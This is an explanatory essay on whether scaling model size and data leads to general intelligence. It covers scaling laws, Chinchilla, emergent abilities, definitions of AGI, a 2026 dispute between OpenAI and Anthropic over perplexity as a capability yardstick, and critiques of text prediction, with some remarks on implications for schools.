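# Will scaling data and model size produce general intelligence, and does it give schools what they need?

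## What is the claim that scaling leads to general intelligence?

Scaling means making an AI model larger, training it on more data, or both, and either change takes more computation. Since about 2020 it has been the usual way to improve language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many people who build these models expect scaling to lead eventually to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its plainest sense means ability across the range of cognitive tasks that people can do or learn. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) attributes this expectation to a large part of the research community and nearly all of the industry. Kriuk accepts that the gains from scaling are real and disputes only that they lead to general intelligence, arguing that a bigger model covers more tasks but people still have to design it, tune it and fit it to new work.

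### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

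The model's parameters start out random, so its first predictions are random too. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe training as a loop. The model receives a fragment such as "the cat jumped on the" and predicts the next word. A formula scores the prediction against the actual next word, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. The loop then repeats with another fragment. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word in the text is the correct answer, so developers can use as much text as they can collect. Afterwards they test the model on text they held back, to check that it has not just memorised the training text.

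The model's score is called the loss. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. In base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern.

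That essay also explains what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character of English rather than per token. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. A model that has learned how often each letter and space occurs gets down to around 5. Learning spelling and punctuation brings the loss to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Improvements after that look tiny. In a sentence about someone named Janelle, for example, a model that always picks "she" over "he" beats a model that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. People doing the same prediction task manage about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the last fractions of a bit matter most, because by then the model's only remaining errors are on text that takes common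 sense or reasoning to predict. He acknowledges that this could have failed in practice. The method might have needed more text than exists, or the model might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

The training described so far is pretraining, the first and broadest stage. It teaches a model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a question well, so developers train the model further on a different signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Econlib describes in a 2026 rereading of an older AI essay, people rate the model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as a sum or code that must pass a test, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Pretraining always uses tokens that somebody has already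 written as its targets, whereas training with verifiable rewards scores only the result of the model's own attempt, so the solution need not exist in any human text.

These later stages used to be small compared with pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the major gains now come from using more compute for reinforcement learning, while pretraining also continues to improve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in late 2025 that developers were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was going by what people post on Twitter (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Developers can also use more compute while a model answers, by letting it write out long reasoning first. People now count this inference compute as a form of scaling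 too.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong scaling claim is that larger models and more data are enough to reach general intelligence without new ideas. The weak claim is that scaling is the main driver of progress, but other methods are also needed.

When a larger model does better than a smaller one, that supports the weak claim but leaves the strong one open, because it doesn't show that the improvement will continue all the way to general intelligence. If some ability turns out to need a new method, that counts against the strong claim but not the weak one. Someone who holds the weak claim can therefore agree with most of what critics of scaling say and still expect most future progress to come from compute.

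The labels "strong" and "weak" are confusing because writers define them differently. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses "strong" in roughly the sense above: once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train bigger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. It attributes the "weak" version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2020. In this version, researchers must still find the right algorithms one at a time, somewhat as if rebuilding the brain module by module, and scale each one as they find it. For Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the weak hypothesis is that loss falls along a regular curve as compute rises, and the strong one is that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as loss falls. They conclude that the weak version is testable but not very interesting on its own, and that nobody can falsify the strong version because its supporters do not name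 in advance which abilities will appear or when.

That verdict is about unpredictable abilities, and it does not settle whether scale is sufficient for general intelligence. Even if researchers could forecast every new ability exactly, those abilities might fall well short of general intelligence. But part of the criticism also applies to the claim that scaling will get there. If the claim specifies no size or date, no failure can refute it, since a defender can always reply that the model was too small.

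### From "The Bitter Lesson" to "the game is over"

*The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), is the text people cite most often for the scaling idea, and it is more cautious than its reputation. It describes a sequence that recurred in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps for a while. Then it stops helping, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later, through search and programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal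 tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton concludes that two kinds of method, search and learning, keep improving as computation grows. He makes no forecast about AGI, and he does not say that enlarging one particular kind of model will be enough. He asks for systems that can discover things as people do, instead of systems that contain what people have already discovered. A network trained to predict human writing is arguably the second kind. "The Bitter Lesson" therefore supports the weak claim as well as a handful of historical cases can, but it gives the strong claim much less support.

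GPT-3 made the strong claim look plausible to more people. It was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it in the same basic way, to predict the next word of internet text. Surprisingly, it could take up a task from a few examples typed into its input, with no change to its parameters, even though nobody had built in this ability. If a user showed it several solved anagrams and then an unsolved one, it would often solve it. It could do the same with arithmetic, translation and the analogy questions from American college entrance tests.

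Even so, the first reaction was cool. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's follow-up two years later, recalls a consensus that the paper was a disappointment because a model more than a hundred times larger had made only moderate gains on the standard tests. The gains were indeed moderate, but the ability to learn from examples in the input was new in kind. Gwern took this ability as evidence that more scale would bring more surprises, but admitted in the 2020 essay to not knowing what larger models would learn, or knowing of anyone who did.

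In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could perform hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. A journalist compared it to a games console with 600 games stored on it, as opposed to one game that a person can play in 600 ways. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, answered on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" This slogan bluntly states the strong claim, but his full thread, reprinted in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, makes the weak claim or something close to it. He wrote that the models had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data", and that research on problems such as memory was needed. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the approach, conceded in his reply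 that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough. They still disagreed about a good deal, mainly whether AI also needs ideas drawn from how people reason and represent concepts.

The weak and strong claims still appear together. The Hans India's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaling current systems would be at the minimum "a key component" of AGI and could be "the entirety of the AGI system". The first half of his statement is the weak claim and the second half allows for the strong one, so it can be reported as either. In the interview mentioned above, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted a return to an age of research. He expected that making models another hundred times larger would help but would not transform what they can do. He therefore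 rejects the strong claim, but his view is compatible with much of the weak one.

In Econlib's rereading of Sutton, the writer agrees with him about the direction of progress but objects that scaling alone is not enough, because models also needed human feedback and better designs. A reader replied that asking for better learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. The reader is right, since Sutton never said that scale alone was enough, though the writer is also right that this stronger claim does not follow from Sutton's essay. The reader also suggested that continuing the present trend to 2030 may produce AGI at expert level in work that people can do remotely. That is a much larger claim than Sutton's and needs its own evidence.

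One can defend the strong claim against the growing list of extra methods by counting them as scaling too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that it had never been about language models in particular. According to a summary of the interview by Stellar Moments, its ingredients include compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and an objective that can absorb more compute. Reinforcement learning fits this description as well as pretraining does. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that pretraining had a public record of how loss improved with compute, that reinforcement learning had no such public law, and that it was no longer clear what the hypothesis was. The broad version may well be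 true, but the more methods it includes, the less we can infer from it about what more parameters and more text will do by themselves.

### What would count as general intelligence

The term "general intelligence" is also loosely defined. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers only work that people pay for, and it doesn't specify how a system must acquire its abilities.

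The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that psychologists had given of human intelligence and distilled them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter also wrote it as a formula:

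$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, meaning any world or task that a computer could in principle simulate and that gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over all such environments. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only in chess, which has a small weight, and gets almost no reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

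The formula gives an exact general definition, but nobody can use it directly as a test because no program can compute K in general. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) identifies two more problems. The score depends on which reference computer is used to measure program length, and that choice is arbitrary. The score also depends almost entirely on environments that fit in 100 bits or fewer, which are very simple and make up a tiny fraction of all environments. An agent could therefore score highly and still be unable to do practical work such as accounting.

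The AI researcher François Chollet takes a third approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from experience, so skill gained from unlimited training data is weak evidence of intelligence.

Suppose a company trains a system on millions of recorded hours of every kind of office work, until it does most paid work better than people and without supervision. The system meets OpenAI's definition of general intelligence, but it may do badly by Chollet's standard if it needs another few thousand hours of recordings whenever a job changes. The reverse is true of a six-year-old, who can learn an unfamiliar card game in ten minutes but outperforms nobody at economically valuable work. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and they think the answer depends on whether we consider what someone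 can do immediately or what they can do after a chance to learn.

Whether real systems count as AGI also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current models are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass under a definition based on performance at a chosen set of tasks, but it failed under one based on the full profile of human mental abilities and under one based on learning new skills. Under an economic definition like OpenAI's, the result was indeterminate because there was too little evidence that the models could replace workers broadly. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and newer models may score differently on each measure. But the systems were the same throughout, so the disagreement came from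 the definitions. Better models will not remove it unless they can pass every definition at once.

Money has depended on how AGI is defined. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people who offer them, and they cite a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they revised their terms so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones, as Aguilera Briones recounts. That same month, in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term. An interested party can still propose a sound definition, but an announcement that scaling has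 "reached AGI" carries little information until one knows whose definition it uses.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

All of these definitions allow a system to have more or less intelligence. Altman has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" spent on training and running it. Taken literally, this means that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Some people reject the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. The writer Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, replies that nobody has shown that it does.

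Brock borrows the argument from the psychologist Joel Michell, who held in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its instances can be both ordered and added, as lengths can. An IQ score gives only the order. It places a person relative to a group's average, it has no zero, and a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness also gives only the order. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Brock makes the same complaint about the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler and then extrapolated from that progression. School grades are ordered, but they are not necessarily equally spaced along a single dimension.

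Brock traces the main reply to Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children's scores on different mental tests were correlated, so a child who scored high on one was likely to score high on another. Psychologists call the common factor g, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter survey rival theories, including Louis Thurstone's seven primary abilities and Howard Gardner's separate "intelligences", and report that many psychologists now combine these views in a hierarchy, with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it. This is good evidence that mental abilities are correlated in people, but it does not meet Michell's demand, because researchers can use a correlation to rank people and predict their results without showing that what they are ranking comes in amounts. We also can't safely assume that the same pattern holds for machines. Spearman's children had human brains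 and broadly similar lives, and a model that excels at law exams may not be good at the other things that people with high law scores are usually good at.

The strong scaling claim mostly survives this objection, because it requires only that some sufficiently large model can do everything on the list, and we can check that without a scale. The objection weakens the extrapolations more. Loss is a quantity, since bits can be added and zero means perfect prediction, so it is legitimate to draw a straight line through measurements of it. Drawing such a line for "intelligence" requires a further argument about which abilities come with each reduction in loss, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found that supporters of scaling make no exact predictions about this.

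### Two claims about schools

Critics of scaling in education make two separate claims. The first is that the measures by which scaling looks successful, such as loss and scores on standard tests of AI, do not track teaching and learning. A model might solve every problem in a textbook and still be poor at working out why a student got one wrong, and a student might finish more exercises with its help without becoming able to do more alone. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled a general version of this worry, summarised by Econlib, in which people who adopt AI need to know how reliable it is on their own task but usually see an overall score. The second claim is that forecasts drawn from scaling are a poor guide for planning schools. A school system that changes its curriculum or teacher training has to live with the result for years, and a curve of falling loss does not show which parts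 of a teacher's work a machine will be able to do, or when.

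## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a language model's loss to its number of parameters, the amount of text it trains on and the compute used. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes, record each one's final loss and fit a curve through the results. They can then extend the curve to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once. Predicting what that model will be able to do requires a second step, from loss to ability, which is much less reliable.

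### The 2020 law

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 23 billion tokens. They measured the loss on 660 million tokens held back from training. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. They also varied the amount of text, the length of training and the shape of the network.

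Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other quantities were not holding the model back. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed amount always multiplies the output by a fixed amount. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whether the model was tiny or large. For compute, the formula was

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

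where C is the compute and C_c is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute, well divided between size and data, therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of trends that covered more than six orders of magnitude. They did note that the line must flatten somewhere, because no model can reach zero loss on real text.

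The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Increasing the network's size and training data together lowered the loss, but increasing one while holding the other fixed soon brought diminishing gains.

The law also implied how to divide additional compute (C) between model size and text. The fitted optimal model size grew as C to the power 0.73, and the optimal amount of text as C to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times larger, train it on only 3.5 times as much text, and stop well before the loss levels off. Models from the next two years largely fit this pattern. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

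### Chinchilla and the case for more data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the large language models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

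The team used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute. The first trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes on each. A bigger model has to train on less text when the budget is fixed, and loss was lowest at an intermediate size. The third fitted a single formula to all the runs. In the three methods, the best model size grew as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 study. So a developer with a hundred times the compute should make the model roughly ten times larger and train it on roughly ten times as much text.

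Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the last part of the decline reduces the loss substantially. The 2020 study used the same schedule for all its models. A loss measured partway through a long schedule is worse than the loss of a model whose schedule ends at that point, so Kaplan and colleagues underestimated how well models could perform with short training. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend curves slightly, so very small models are a poor guide to large ones.

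They tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. This is good evidence for their conclusion, though they acknowledged that it is only one comparison at large scale.

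Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer also pays to run the model after training, and a smaller model is cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train a small model on many more tokens than the rule recommends. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

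### A worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

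This loss uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Another way to express it is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 7 equally likely tokens.

For Chinchilla, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. The data term, calculated the same way, is 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives 1.94. The table repeats the calculation for Gopher and two imaginary models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times the compute.

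| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 | 5.8 |
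| Perfect predictor | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 5.4 |

The table shows that nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from training on too little text. It also shows how fast returns diminish. Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the remaining distance to the floor, so the first lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next by only 0.06. The formula doesn't predict what a model can do at a loss of 1.75 that it could not do at 1.81, so it can't show whether such a small change matters.

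The constants are known less precisely than their decimal places imply. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data points from one of the original paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. The published constants fitted those points poorly, and their own fit put the floor at about 1.82. With their constants, the loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model with ten times the parameters and training data. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, which is more than the loss falls with a hundredfold increase in compute under either set of constants. We can be fairly confident that loss keeps falling as models and data grow, but much less confident about how much further it can fall.

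Long extrapolations are even less reliable. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues projected an ideal training set of 216 trillion tokens by one method and 1,425 trillion by another. They also assumed that a model is trained on text without repeating any, which is harder to arrange at such sizes.

### A lower loss does not raise every score

Even an exactly correct loss forecast gives only an average over all the text in a test set, and two models with slightly different averages can differ a lot on particular tasks. The losses the formula predicts for Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.06, but Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6% on RACE-h, a reading comprehension test taken from English exams for high-school students.

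The improvement was also uneven. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. On BIG-bench, a broader collection of tasks, it did worse on 4 of 62, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Some of this may be chance, because each subject has few questions. But Chinchilla's prediction scores also improved less on mathematics. It needed about 16% fewer bits than Gopher to encode a collection of old books and only 3% fewer to encode mathematics problems. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla may have seen more of the test text during training, which could inflate gains like the one on books.

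People did not foresee the MMLU score either. In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best model would reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast in March 2022.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases that looked even harder to forecast. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until about 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply, although the loss fell smoothly as the models grew.

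*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that sudden jumps in a model's score often result from how its answers are scored. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per token the score is 17%, at 90% it is 59%, and at 98% it is 90%. The model can improve steadily at single tokens while its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

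When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, its improvement looked much less sudden. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench occurred under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

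I think this mostly settles the question of whether something abrupt happens inside the model, at least for tasks like arithmetic.

It helps much less with forecasting. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so people often care about the all-or-nothing score. Predicting that score requires knowing how the chance of getting each token right will rise on that particular task, which average loss over web text does not show. Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that the loss on correct answers improves before the scores do. Multiple-choice scores are harder still to predict because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

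### Forecasting scores on tasks

Researchers have tried to fit the missing second step directly by plotting task scores against loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data of this kind and found that a simple predictable trend fitted well in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up, such as using a different validation text, could change the trend. Forecasting can still work for some tasks, but a developer cannot assume in advance that a given task will be one of them.

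Other forecasts don't use loss. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the scores of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, and checked them against past results. Some of the methods predict a score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a common factor in many benchmark results or a rating based on people's comparisons of models, and use that to predict the score. Release date stands in for every kind of improvement at once, though it causes none of them. That includes improvements from training after pretraining, which loss doesn't cover.

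### The 2026 dispute over perplexity

That limitation became the subject of a public disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress that companies could use to set safety limits. He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text, so the quality of the predictions is the natural thing to track. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step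 up, and suggested Pachocki's measure as a yardstick.

OpenAI also published its models' losses on internal source code that the company keeps out of training. These fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the point at which models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The losses can be below the floor of 1.69 in the Chinchilla formula because each floor applies to a particular kind of text and a particular way of splitting it into tokens, and computer code is much more predictable than most writing.

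Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling study, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists three drawbacks: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

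The figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback well. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the index rose by 22 points. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks below o1 and o3. The index is Anthropic's own, but the research organisation Epoch AI has a public index with similar scores for the two reasoning models, o1 (142.67) and o3 (147.06).

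These results refute the idea that a finished model's ability can be inferred from its pretraining loss. They don't refute the scaling laws, which predict that loss and not scores on a capability index. Pachocki's broader argument is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the long written reasoning of o1 and o3, and the GPT model with the lower loss has the higher score. Better prediction may also make reinforcement learning more effective. A proper test would apply the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses, and these four models don't provide that comparison.

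Comparing companies is even harder. Each company measures loss on its own code, so oaoage notes that one can compare only the slopes of the curves. Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss per token even if the model is no worse. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in token length between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

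GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on that curve, although they are almost three years apart. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The loss alone would not have shown most of what changed in those years.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different complaint about the same graph, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, placing fluent conversation at about 0.99, for instance, in the table reproduced in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). A developer in 2022 could have extended the curve and forecast that a later model would reach 0.76, but could not have told from the curve that models would begin to solve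 open mathematical problems at that loss.

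## Is predicting text the wrong target?

Some critics of scaling would object even to a perfect forecast of abilities from loss, because they think developers are lowering the wrong number. Their argument has several versions, but most fit this outline:

1. Training changes a model's parameters only to improve its score on a stated objective.
2. A language model's objective is to predict text that people have written.
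3. A system can predict text well without understanding what the text is about and without aims of its own.
4. So more scaling produces better predictors of text, which is not progress towards general intelligence.

The first premise is true, but an objective determines only which outputs score well, not how the model produces them. A student can get the same mark on a French exam by learning French or by memorising last year's answers. The second premise is accurate for pretraining but not for the later stages. The third, that a system can predict well without understanding, is the most disputed. Even if it is true, the conclusion also requires evidence that trained models actually predict this way.

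### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. They use "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. That intention usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened. A listener understands by working back from the words to the intention, and text alone supplies only the words.

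Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from their statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. It has never come across a coconut or a rope, but when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

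Bender and Koller allow some exceptions. They accept that a system trained on public collections of computer code could learn something about what the code means if it can recognise the code's unit tests, which pair a program's input with its expected output. They also exempt systems trained on text combined with pictures, or on reading-comprehension questions with marked answers. These exceptions matter more now than in 2020, because developers train chatbots on human ratings, on problems with checkable answers and often on images. The strict argument therefore applies to pretraining on text but to few finished products.

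Today's chatbots give sensible answers to the bear question, but that does not refute the argument either. A defender can attribute the answers to the extra training, or reply that a good answer doesn't require understanding. Bender and Koller themselves give the second reply about translation. They suggest that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on paired sentences, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They do predict that a text-only system would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversation test, but passing any number of tests can't show that the tests were sensitive enough. The argument may be right about the word "understanding", but it is a poor guide to what a model will be unable to do.

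### Data in place of intelligence

Gary Marcus is more concerned with reliability. In May 2022 he described scaling as the use of huge amounts of data, mostly records of human behaviour, "as a substitute for intelligence", a phrase he repeats in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* (late 2025). A system built this way can do well where it has many similar examples, but he expected it to keep inventing facts, reasoning badly and failing on unusual cases. He had made the "wrong target" argument directly two months earlier, in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", where he wrote that the measures that improved with scale were about predicting words, which was not the comprehension that AI needed. He reprints the passage in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025).

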